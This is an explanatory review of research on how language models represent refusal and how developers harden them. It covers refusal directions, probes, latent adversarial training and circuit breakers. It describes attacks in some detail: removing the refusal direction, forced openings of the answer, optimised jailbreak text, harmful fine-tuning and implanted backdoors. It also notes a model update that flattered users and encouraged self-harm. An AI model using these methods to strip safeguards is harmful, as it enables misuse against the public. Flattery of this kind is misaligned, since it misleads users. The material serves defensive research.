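# Hardening AI models against attacks on their internal representations

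## Activations, probes and attacks on them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Developers train most of these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer system. Whether a model refuses depends on patterns in the numbers it computes as it answers. Researchers have learned to locate, measure and change some of these patterns, and attackers can use the same knowledge to switch off refusal. Defenders can also use it to build models that keep refusing despite interference, or to detect misuse as it happens.

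### Tokens, layers and directions

Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a list of usually several thousand numbers for each token. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a change and adds it to the list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and the running activation that every layer reads from and adds to is called the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes these streams as running in parallel, one for each token position, until a last step turns the final state back into tokens.

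Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms what has collected at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the whole thing as a sum:

activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

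The activation at any layer is the token's starting list of numbers plus everything that earlier layers have added. Information written early therefore tends to stay available to later layers and to anyone who reads the activations. Adding to or subtracting from the activation at a middle layer also changes the input to every later layer.

Meaning in the residual stream seems to lie in directions, which are particular mixtures of all its numbers. A single number rarely means much. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the stream to a wide radio band with room for millions of channels that hardly interfere with one another. The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how strongly the activation points that way. To calculate it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. For example, the activation (2, −1, 3) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) give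 a projection of 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 times the direction from the activation leaves (1.76, −1.32, 3), which has a projection of zero. This removes everything the activation carried along that direction and leaves the rest intact.

The hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in activation space is a useful approximation that holds in some settings, according to Barez and colleagues. They list counterexamples in which a model represents something in a curved or otherwise nonlinear way.

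### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number x in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b; flag the prompt if the score exceeds the threshold

To train a probe, the developer collects prompts labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, stores the activations from one layer, and uses an optimiser to find the weights that best separate the two groups. A prompt has many tokens, so the probe also needs a way to combine their scores, the simplest being to average them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that probes appeal to companies that serve models to the public because the model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only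 a small calculation, whereas using a second language model to read every conversation could double the computing bill.

The weights of a linear probe form a direction, so its score is a projection onto that direction plus a constant. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to decide anything. Barez and colleagues stress that showing this requires intervening on the activations and checking whether behaviour changes.

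### How refusal arises and how it fails

A model trained only to continue text will continue harmful text too. Models learn to refuse in later training, when developers show them examples of harmful requests followed by polite refusals and often also reward answers that human raters prefer. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) points out that these objectives don't constrain how the model arranges refusal internally, so they don't require a backup if one part fails.

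The way a model represents refusal internally can be surprisingly simple. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared average activations on harmful and harmless prompts in the chat models of the time and obtained a refusal direction. When they added this direction to the activations on harmless instructions, the models refused those too. One refused to describe the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Other directions may also steer refusal, and Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from this result that only one does.

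The refusal signal is also distinct from the signal that a request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the fixed template text that follows it, just before the answer starts. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, they grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. When a model wrongly accepted harmful requests, their activations at the end of the request were still, on average, closer to the harmful group. When it wrongly refused harmless requests, their activations there were closer to the harmless group. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models (trained them further) on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply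 with new harmful requests, but the harm signal barely changed. These results come from three small open models from 2023 and 2024.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, also measured both signals during the answer, and found the same separate directions in five model families. They examined three kinds of prompt that had elicited harmful answers. Role-play framings lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Requests disguised as code lowered both. Rewordings lowered only the harm signal, and the model complied even though the refusal signal stayed high, which is evidence against the view that the refusal direction alone determines whether a model refuses. The harm signal returned during the answer, strongly after role-play and rewording and more weakly after the code disguise. Chua and colleagues take this to mean that the signal arrives too late, after the prompt has already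 set the course of the answer. That seems plausible, but these measurements do not establish why the signal had no effect.

Coalson and Hong found that prompts alone can weaken a model's refusal direction. All six prompt attacks they measured did so, by up to 83 per cent compared with the plain harmful request. They call this kind of refusal fail-open because it defaults to compliance when part of it fails.

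### Two attackers

What an attacker can do with any of this depends mostly on access.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Whoever has the weights has white-box access, meaning that they can read and change both the weights and the activations. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has the model, a private collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and unlimited computing time offline, and who can try many variants of an attack and keep the best. The defender acts once, before release, and never sees the attacker's prompts. Separate filters that ship with the model don't stop the attacker, because users can trivially disable them, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes.

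Developers also cannot recall a model's weights once they release them. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm, which it could not have done with gpt-oss-120b. A careful developer therefore has to plan for the worst tampering before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists fine-tuning, activation steering, direct editing, merging with other models and several further kinds of tampering, and concludes that existing safeguards typically fail across this range.

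A hosted model runs on the developer's machines, and the user can only send it text. In the threat model Chua and colleagues adopt, attackers may adjust their prompts from turn to turn but cannot change the weights, the developer's standing instructions or the training data. They can still change the activations through their choice of words. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what a host can do in response: update the filters, cut off an account, monitor patterns of use or shut the service down. Developers lose all of these options when they release a model openly.

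The two situations overlap somewhat. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model that they cannot download, which gives them limited access to its weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to study an open model to find flaws in a similar closed one. It adds that many users lack both the skill and the desire to remove safeguards, but the few who are highly motivated are a concern.

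The attacks themselves come in five families:

- Direction removal: the attacker estimates the refusal direction and subtracts it from the activations, or edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along it.
- Disturbance of activations: the attacker, again with white-box access, adds some other change to the activations that pushes the model towards compliance.
- Prompts that suppress refusal: the attacker words or disguises a request so that the refusal signal, the harm signal or both stay weak.
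- Forced openings of the answer: the attacker supplies the first few words in a compliant tone, and the model continues from there.
- Harmful fine-tuning: the attacker trains the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing.

Harmful fine-tuning limits how well any defence can protect open weights. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so defenders can only hope to make the process burdensome. Brugere and colleagues treat harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat and don't test it, so a defence that resists direction removal in their tests may not resist fine-tuning.

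### Four routes to a defence

A developer who knows where a model represents refusal and harm can deliberately damage those activations during training and train the model to refuse anyway. Brugere and colleagues object that harmful and harmless prompts remain as easy to tell apart in the activations as before, so an attacker can estimate a new direction from other prompts or at another layer. They prefer to hide the signal, so that the attacker's estimate is useless but the model still refuses.

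A developer can also monitor the signal with a probe that flags suspicious prompts for blocking or closer review. Another option is to have testers attack the protected system, then train the next version of the model or the probe on the attacks that work.

The usefulness of each of these defenses depends on who has access to the model's weights. A probe protects a hosted model but not an open one, because anyone running the open model can leave the probe out. Of these defenses, only changes to the weights remain after an open release. Developers can keep using failures to improve a hosted model's defenses for as long as the service runs, but they can't update a copy of an open model once someone has downloaded it.

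Hiding and monitoring can also conflict. If a defence makes harmful and harmless prompts look alike along some direction, a probe that reads that direction can't tell them apart either. The probe might be able to read the harm signal elsewhere, since Zhao and colleagues found it at a different position and along a different direction from refusal. But a developer who wants both protections would have to test them together.

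### Counting the errors

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer sought. A simple way to measure it is to search each answer for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if none appears. Arditi and colleagues added a classifier for harmful content because phrase matching does not check whether the text makes sense or contains anything harmful. According to Brugere and colleagues, phrase matching tends to overstate attack success. This is to be expected, since a rambling answer with no refusal phrase counts as a success.

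Even with a better judge, attack success rate can mislead, because a model that refuses everything or produces gibberish scores zero. Brugere and colleagues therefore measure four things besides harm: over-refusal (the share of harmless requests refused), coherence (whether the answer is well-formed text), directness (whether it addresses the question) and the score on a general knowledge test. In their benchmark, one small Llama model trained to withstand worst-case disturbance of its activations had a near-perfect harm score of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. On harm alone, it would have ranked above defences that leave the model usable, but it also refused 86 per cent of the harmless test prompts.

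An average over attacks can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one that works. For adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted with the defence in mind, the defence's worst result matters, not its mean. Brugere and colleagues report both the mean and the worst result.

A probe's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging lowers the first rate and raises the second. Because harmful prompts are rare in ordinary traffic, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false positives than correct detections. If a service receives a million prompts a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, a probe with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would flag 9,999 harmless prompts and at most 100 harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests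 for help with cyberattacks, gave false positives on ordinary traffic the most weight when they set their thresholds. False positives are harder to avoid in cybersecurity than in most subjects, because a request for help with an attack can closely resemble the everyday work of defending a network.

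## Measurements that locate refusal inside a model

To protect refusal, a developer first has to find the activations it depends on. Most researchers start from the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. For each model, Arditi and colleagues recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and calculated the difference in means:

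r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Both averages come from the same layer and token position. Subtracting one from the other cancels out what the two sets of prompts have in common, such as the template around them. The resulting vector points in the direction along which the two sets differ on average, and its length is the distance between the two averages.

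Suppose that an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand, and that the difference in means came out as (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has a length of 1. The activation (5, 5) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 on it. Direction removal subtracts that score times the unit direction:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

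Here it takes away 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

The calculation gives a different candidate at every layer and at every token of the template text that follows the user's request. Arditi and colleagues chose one per model by testing the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind.

### Adding and removing a direction

Like a probe, a difference in means shows only a correlation. If the harmful prompts mentioned chemicals and the harmless ones didn't, both methods would pick up chemistry, whether or not the model uses it to decide whether to refuse. Researchers therefore test a candidate direction with two interventions.

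In the addition test, researchers add r to the activations on harmless prompts. In the example, a harmless activation of (1, 2) would become (4, 6), and its score would rise from 2.2 to 7.2. If the direction can cause refusal, the model should refuse these prompts. In the removal test, researchers remove the direction from the activations on harmful prompts. They do this at every layer and token position, because a later layer could otherwise add it back. If refusal depends on the direction, the model should stop refusing.

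Arditi and colleagues ran the removal test on 100 harmful instructions and the addition test on 100 harmless ones. Without these interventions, the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. A developer can run the removal test before release to see how much of a model's refusal depends on one direction.

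Both tests need controls. A large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model, so researchers compare the result with the effect of a random direction. A model will also stop refusing if removing the direction breaks it, so they check that its answers to harmless prompts stay the same. Even a result that passes these checks doesn't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues accept that theirs might represent "harm" or "danger", or no concept that we can name. They describe the study as an existence proof and say that their method of extracting the direction is probably not the best.

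### One direction or many

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) describes a better method, which found more than one direction. The method starts with a random vector and adjusts it in small steps until it passes both tests. It also penalises any vector whose removal changes the model's answers to harmless prompts.

Removing the difference in means tends to lower a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The loss was about 40 per cent smaller on average across seven models when Wollschläger and colleagues instead removed the direction optimised with this penalty. The largest model they tested normally scored 70.8, compared with 63.3 without the difference in means and 67.9 without the optimised direction. Some of what the difference in means captures therefore seems to have little to do with refusal.

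Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for sets of perpendicular directions whose positive mixtures all control refusal. If b₁ and b₂ are in such a set, for example, 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ should control refusal too. Together, these mixtures form a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest samples controlled refusal less well as the number of dimensions grew, though the decline was slower in larger Qwen models.

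Five perpendicular directions might still belong to a single mechanism. Removing one does not change how strongly the activations point along the others at that layer, but it can change this at later layers, which compute from the altered activations. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction perpendicular to the difference in means, the activations in later layers pointed less strongly along the difference in means. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing either of two directions not change how strongly the activations point along the other at any layer.

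Several directions met this standard and still affected refusal more than random ones did, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In a Gemma model with two billion weights, removing more of them together suppressed refusal further, and removing four or more suppressed it more than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means taken from different layers did not increase the effect. This contrast is the best evidence that the independent directions belong to different mechanisms, but the combined removal was tested in only that one model. All the searches also used the same example refusals and answers as targets, which Wollschläger and colleagues had generated by adding or removing the difference in means. They acknowledge that sharing these examples may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

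Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether prompts can affect a direction found this way by optimising text to suppress one of the independent directions. The text weakened the direction considerably, and the model answered 36 per cent of the harmful requests. An attacker who can only send prompts may therefore be able to weaken these directions too.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when they lack an ability or the request leaves out something they need. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a difference in means for each of 11 categories of refusal, using 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones. They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the Gemma model for which they report the comparison, most pairs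 scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually score close to 0, so these directions differ but have much in common. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing information or ability.

In all three models that Joad and colleagues studied, adding almost any of the 11 directions raised refusal to between 90 and 100 per cent, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which made one model refuse only about half the prompts. The wording of the refusals varied by direction, from moral judgements to terse statements of confusion or reminders that the model isn't human. Simply adding a refusal direction therefore looks unpromising as a defence, because it also makes the model refuse harmless prompts.

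Removal gave less uniform results. On a pool of harmful prompts that the models normally refused, removing the direction calculated from general safety prompts ended refusal in only 2 to 14 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories ended it in 70 to 87 per cent. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals and left many others in place, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures on the pooled prompts. Still, the mixed direction's results suggest that the choice of prompts used to calculate a direction matters a great deal. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful instructions from four collections, which may partly explain why a single direction worked so well for them.

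Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions had in common. These networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A small set of features recurred across the categories, and a larger set appeared in only one or a few. This would explain why different directions have such similar effects. But the analysis covered two models and only the token position just before the answer. Joad and colleagues also say that their interventions don't establish that these directions cause refusal in normal use.

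The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction can be enough to stop refusal. Their result leaves open whether removing a different direction would also work, and whether the same direction would work for every kind of prompt. Brugere and colleagues say that a single direction controls refusal "to first order", which seems about right for chat models of this size.

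### Testing for harm instead of refusal

The addition test cannot distinguish a direction that represents refusal from one that represents harm. Zhao and colleagues calculated a harm direction from activations at the end of the user's request and a refusal direction from activations at the end of the template. In one Llama 3 model, adding the harm direction at the most effective layer made the model refuse 94 per cent of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harm direction was much less effective in the other two models. The two directions are nevertheless nearly perpendicular in a Llama 2 model, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1.

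To separate the harm direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues gave the model an instruction and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the instruction could cause harm. Making the model more inclined to refuse should favour "No", while making it see more harm should favour "Certainly". On harmless instructions, adding the harm direction began to flip the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful instructions, subtracting the harm direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

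This is much stronger evidence than the clustering of activations, because it shows the two directions having opposite effects on the same task. It also matters for defence, because if a developer protects only the refusal direction, an attacker could still make the model represent a harmful request as harmless.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the three models without the template text that follows the request. The models refused 96 to 100 per cent of harmful instructions with this text and 59 to 85 per cent without it. Much of the refusal signal therefore seems to form in the last few tokens before the answer, so a measurement taken only at the end of the request could miss it.

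### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out its working in a long chain of thought before it answers, and refusal can arise at any point in that chain. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models using 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain, and scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

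Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, on many prompts in all four models, scores varied widely across chains of thought but barely varied once the chain was fixed. For example, every answer after one chain might score 0, and every answer after another might score 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the average standard deviation of the scores fell to 0.003 when they fixed the chain. This pattern suggests that the outcome was not settled before the chain began, since otherwise it would make no difference which chain the model wrote. Prompts that a model always refuses provide little evidence either way, because every chain may lead to the same refusal.

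They then took 32 prompts per model on which the choice of chain clearly decided the outcome, cut the chains off after each sentence, and let the model continue ten times from each cut. In a Llama model trained to imitate the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first few sentences usually determined whether the model refused. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead one to refusal and the other to compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety rules, the outcome was determined more gradually. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference.

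Direction removal increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models, and it typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models. They may be right, but they also calculated the direction differently, by contrasting prompts that the model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered and averaging over several tokens. A better estimate might do less damage, as the optimised directions did in chat models, so low success with one estimate is weak evidence that reasoning protects refusal.

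### Several directions without a backup

Coalson and Hong removed only the difference-in-means direction from four chat models, and harmful answers increased sharply in every one. They infer that even if refusal involves several directions, any redundancy among them is not functional, because the remaining directions don't sustain refusal.

The inference is sound for the direction they removed. A group of directions protects a model only if some of them can keep it refusing when others fail. If removing any one of them stops refusal, each is another point of failure. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found fall between these two cases, since removing one of the weaker ones stops refusal on only some prompts.

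Prompts can exploit this weakness. Coalson and Hong found that six kinds of prompt attack, or jailbreak, weaken the refusal direction by up to 83 per cent. Some frame the request as role-play or persuasion, and others use text that a search program has optimised. The figure is the largest fall among the six in average cosine similarity with the refusal direction, measured on 200 harmful requests and averaged over layers. It doesn't mean that 83 per cent of attacks succeeded.

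Arditi and colleagues had earlier traced how one such optimised text weakened the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. Certain parts of the model's attention normally draw on the harmful words in the request and produce the refusal direction. When the optimised text was added, they drew on it instead, and their contribution to refusal dropped sharply. Random text of the same length did not have this effect. This analysis covered only one model and one text, so other attacks may suppress the direction differently.

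Together, the removal test and the jailbreak measurements are good evidence that prompts often defeat refusal by suppressing one direction, but they don't show that every successful jailbreak works this way. A jailbreak changes many things in the activations at once, so a more direct test would be to restore the refusal direction while the jailbreak is in place and see whether refusal returns. The rewordings studied by Chua and colleagues are a counterexample, because they obtained harmful answers while the refusal signal stayed high. Coalson and Hong respond by training models to refuse with the measured directions removed, so that the models have to rely on other directions.

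### What the tests can miss

Removing a direction reveals a real weakness if the model stops refusing, but if it keeps refusing, the developer has learned only that removing this direction wasn't enough on these prompts. Brugere and colleagues object that an attacker can always make a new estimate, so a developer who tests only one may mistake a poor choice of direction for a robust model. Joad and colleagues obtained low figures with directions from single categories and high ones from the mixture, which shows how large that mistake could be.

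The difference in means also does not reflect how much activations vary within each group. A gap of 5 between the averages separates harmful from harmless prompts well if activations within each group typically vary by 1, but poorly if they vary by 10. Brugere and colleagues note that newer attacks use this variation and can remove refusal where a method based only on averages fails.

Activations on harmful and harmless prompts can differ and still have the same mean. Suppose the activations on harmful prompts are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and those on harmless prompts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both means are (0, 0), so their difference is zero and neither test would have a direction to use. A model could still easily tell the groups apart by each activation's distance from either axis.

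Coalson and Hong identified ten successive directions in a Llama model while training it with their method. On harmful prompts, the model's activations pointed noticeably along the first five directions but hardly at all along the last five. When they removed all ten, the model still refused nearly every harmful prompt. They suggest that later training had moved refusal into nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions cannot find, but they did not test this.

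## Training against worst-case changes to activations

With latent adversarial training (LAT), a developer can train a model to keep refusing without first measuring any direction in its activations. "Latent" refers to the model's hidden activations, and adversarial training means training a model on attacks against itself. For each harmful prompt, the developer searches for the change to the activations that does most to make the model comply, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. Because the search starts over for each prompt, it can find unknown weaknesses, including nonlinear ones that a difference in means would miss.

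### How latent adversarial training works

The developer needs a set of harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and a set of ordinary conversations. One round of training has five steps:

1. Run the model on a harmful prompt up to a chosen layer.
2. Add a disturbance to the activations there, run the remaining layers, and calculate how likely the harmful answer has become.
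3. Calculate how a small change to each number in the disturbance would affect that likelihood, and change them all in the most damaging way. If the disturbance grows longer than a set limit, shrink it back to the limit. Repeat this several times.
4. Keep the disturbance in place and adjust the model's weights so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
5. Train the model on ordinary conversations with no disturbance, so that it stays useful.

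The next round needs a new search, because the disturbance that worked best on the old weights may not work on the new ones.

Suppose the activation at the chosen layer is (2, 1), and the later layers calculate a refusal score with weights (0.6, 0.8) and refuse if it is above zero. The score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The disturbance that lowers the score most points in the opposite direction to the weights. If its length is limited to 1, it is (−0.6, −0.8). The activation becomes (1.4, 0.2) and the score falls to 1.0, so the model still refuses. If the limit is 2.5, the disturbance is (−1.5, −2), the activation becomes (0.5, −1), and the score falls to −0.5. The model now complies, which gives training an error to correct. If training moved the activation on this prompt to (3.2, 2.6), the score would be 4.0, and the same disturbance would only lower it to 1.5.

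Training could also fix the model's response to this prompt by adding 2 to the score on every prompt. A harmless prompt that used to score −1 would then score 1, and the model would refuse it. Training on ordinary conversations is meant to prevent this.

Researchers write the whole procedure as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the sum over prompts of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

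Here θ is the model's weights, x the prompt, f the layers up to the chosen one, g the layers after it, δ the disturbance, ε the limit on its length, and y the refusal. The loss L is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y, which is about 0.1 at a probability of 90 per cent and 2.3 at 10 per cent. The attack is the inner maximization over δ, and training is the outer minimization over θ.

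This is the untargeted version, in which the attack only has to make the refusal unlikely. It can do that by making the model produce nonsense, which is no use to a real attacker. In the targeted version, the search instead looks for the disturbance that makes a particular harmful answer ỹ most likely:

δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

Training then adjusts the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ*), y), which makes the refusal likely again.

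If the limit on the disturbance is too small, no disturbance makes the model comply, so it has little to learn. A limit that is too large lets the disturbance overwrite the information about the prompt in the activations, and a model that can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones can only be safe by refusing both. The best layer to disturb also varies. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) reports the most success with fairly early layers in language models. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from disturbing four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit.

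### The first experiments

Both teams wanted models to withstand failures that the developer had not foreseen, and they expected such failures to be easier to provoke by changing activations than to find by searching through inputs. Neither team set out to stop an attacker with white-box access, and Casper, Schulze and colleagues explicitly exclude that attacker.

To test this, researchers implanted backdoors in several models. These are hidden triggers, such as keywords, that make a model misbehave. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data while applying random disturbances, worst-case disturbances to the input, or untargeted LAT. In an image classifier, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68 per cent more than input disturbances did. In a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1 per cent. In a Llama 2 chat model with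 seven billion weights, LAT removed the same backdoors better than input disturbances did with one training set, but worse with another. With some settings, all three methods further entrenched the backdoors. The study did not test jailbreaks.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT against jailbreaks on a Llama 2 and a Llama 3 chat model, using attacks that did not appear in training. On the Llama 3 model, forced openings succeeded 49 per cent of the time before any extra training, 14 per cent after further refusal training, and 7 per cent when the training included LAT. The most effective optimised text succeeded 20, 4 and 1 per cent of the time, respectively. An attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt succeeded 9 per cent of the time before extra training. Refusal training alone raised this to 14 per cent, while training that included LAT lowered it to 3 per cent.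 The model with LAT still answered 99.8 per cent of harmless requests, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent.

The LAT runs also disturbed the model's input, and the Llama 3 experiment had no run with input disturbances alone, so its results don't show how much LAT contributed. The Llama 2 experiment did include such a run, and adding LAT gave the best average resistance. Untargeted LAT, tested on Llama 3, did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks but much worse against forced openings and optimised text.

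These percentages also depend on the judge. When Sheshadri and colleagues used a different automatic judge, the success rate of the rewriting attack on the original Llama 3 model was 54 per cent instead of 9. The ranking of the defences stayed much the same, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the rates. The researchers also found prompts by hand that worked on the Llama 3 model trained with LAT, including one that presented a harmful request as a history question.

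LAT's greatest practical advantage was that it needed much less computation than earlier adversarial training for language models, which searched for harmful text instead of harmful activations. On Llama 2, the earlier method took about 6,600 times as much computation as plain refusal training. Refusal training with LAT took nine times as much as plain refusal training, and it resisted attacks at least as well as the earlier method on nearly every measure.

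Sheshadri and colleagues got even clearer results on backdoors. They took five models with known backdoors and trained them to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. A scoring model then rated their answers to prompts containing the triggers, giving safer answers higher scores. One model scored −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary training and 2.7 after training with LAT. This contrasts with the mixed results that Casper, Schulze and colleagues had on backdoors. The newer study used targeted attacks and a training set of paired good and bad answers, and either could explain the difference.

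They also tried LAT with unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. The original model answered 62.5 per cent of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly. One unlearning method reduced this to 37.4 per cent, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But after at most 20 training steps on the same two examples, the score rose to 63.0 per cent without LAT and 55.4 per cent with it. LAT slowed the return of the knowledge but didn't prevent it, which fits the general finding that fine-tuning can undo safeguards in open models.

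### Disturbing the input instead

A developer can apply the same kind of worst-case disturbance to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. Researchers call these continuous attacks because the numbers can change by any amount, whereas a text attack has to replace one token with another. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that developers train on continuous attacks instead of jailbreak prompts because finding strong prompts takes a lot of computation.

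Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested whether the substitution works. They trained five chat models with between two and seven billion weights, and limited the disturbance of each token to between 5 and 10 per cent of the average size of an embedding. Their loss has three parts:

loss = −log P(refusal, with disturbance) + log P(harmful answer, with disturbance) − log P(useful answer, without disturbance)

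Minimising the loss makes refusals and useful answers more likely and harmful answers less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues also set a lower limit on the first two parts of the loss, so that training doesn't keep optimising on examples the model already handles well.

The trained models resisted three kinds of text attack much better, although training had used none of them, and some models resisted every attempt. The procedure needed 299 times less computation than adversarial training on text. It also caused fewer false refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests with the same grammar as the harmful ones, and the model trained on text attacks often refused them. That model seems to have learned to react to the form of the request.

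The tests of resistance used only 40 harmful prompts, to save computation. If an attack fails on all 40, its true success rate could still be around 7 per cent. The tests are good evidence that resistance to continuous disturbances carries over to text, but they are too small to distinguish a very robust model from a moderately robust one.

### Rerouting harmful answers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that adversarial training often fails against attacks it did not include and tends to make models less capable. Their alternative, representation rerouting, trains the model so that the activations behind harmful answers no longer point in their original direction. They argue that the model has to produce these activations to write a harmful answer, whatever the attack, so the method doesn't search for attacks.

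The training uses two copies of the model, one of which stays frozen. On harmful text, a rerouting loss compares the activations of the two copies by cosine similarity:

rerouting loss = the larger of 0 and cos(original activation, new activation)

If the original activation is (2, 1), a new activation of (2, 0) has a loss of 0.89, and a perpendicular one of (−1, 2) has a loss of 0. Turning the activation past perpendicular doesn't lower the loss further. On harmless text, a retain loss measures the distance between the two copies' activations, which preserves ordinary behaviour. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts until both losses count equally.

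A model that refuses harmful requests rarely produces the activations this method needs. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from their harmful examples, leaving only the answers. For Llama 3, they also added refusals to the harmless set to preserve the model's ability to refuse.

Rerouting cut the rate of harmful answers from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent for Llama 3 and from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent for a Mistral model, averaged over ten conditions, including plain requests. Scores for conversation quality hardly changed. The attacks that directly manipulated Llama 3's embeddings and activations succeeded 80 and 91 per cent of the time before rerouting, and just under 10 per cent after. Researchers have since disputed how well rerouting withstands attacks on embeddings when the attacker can make changes of any size.

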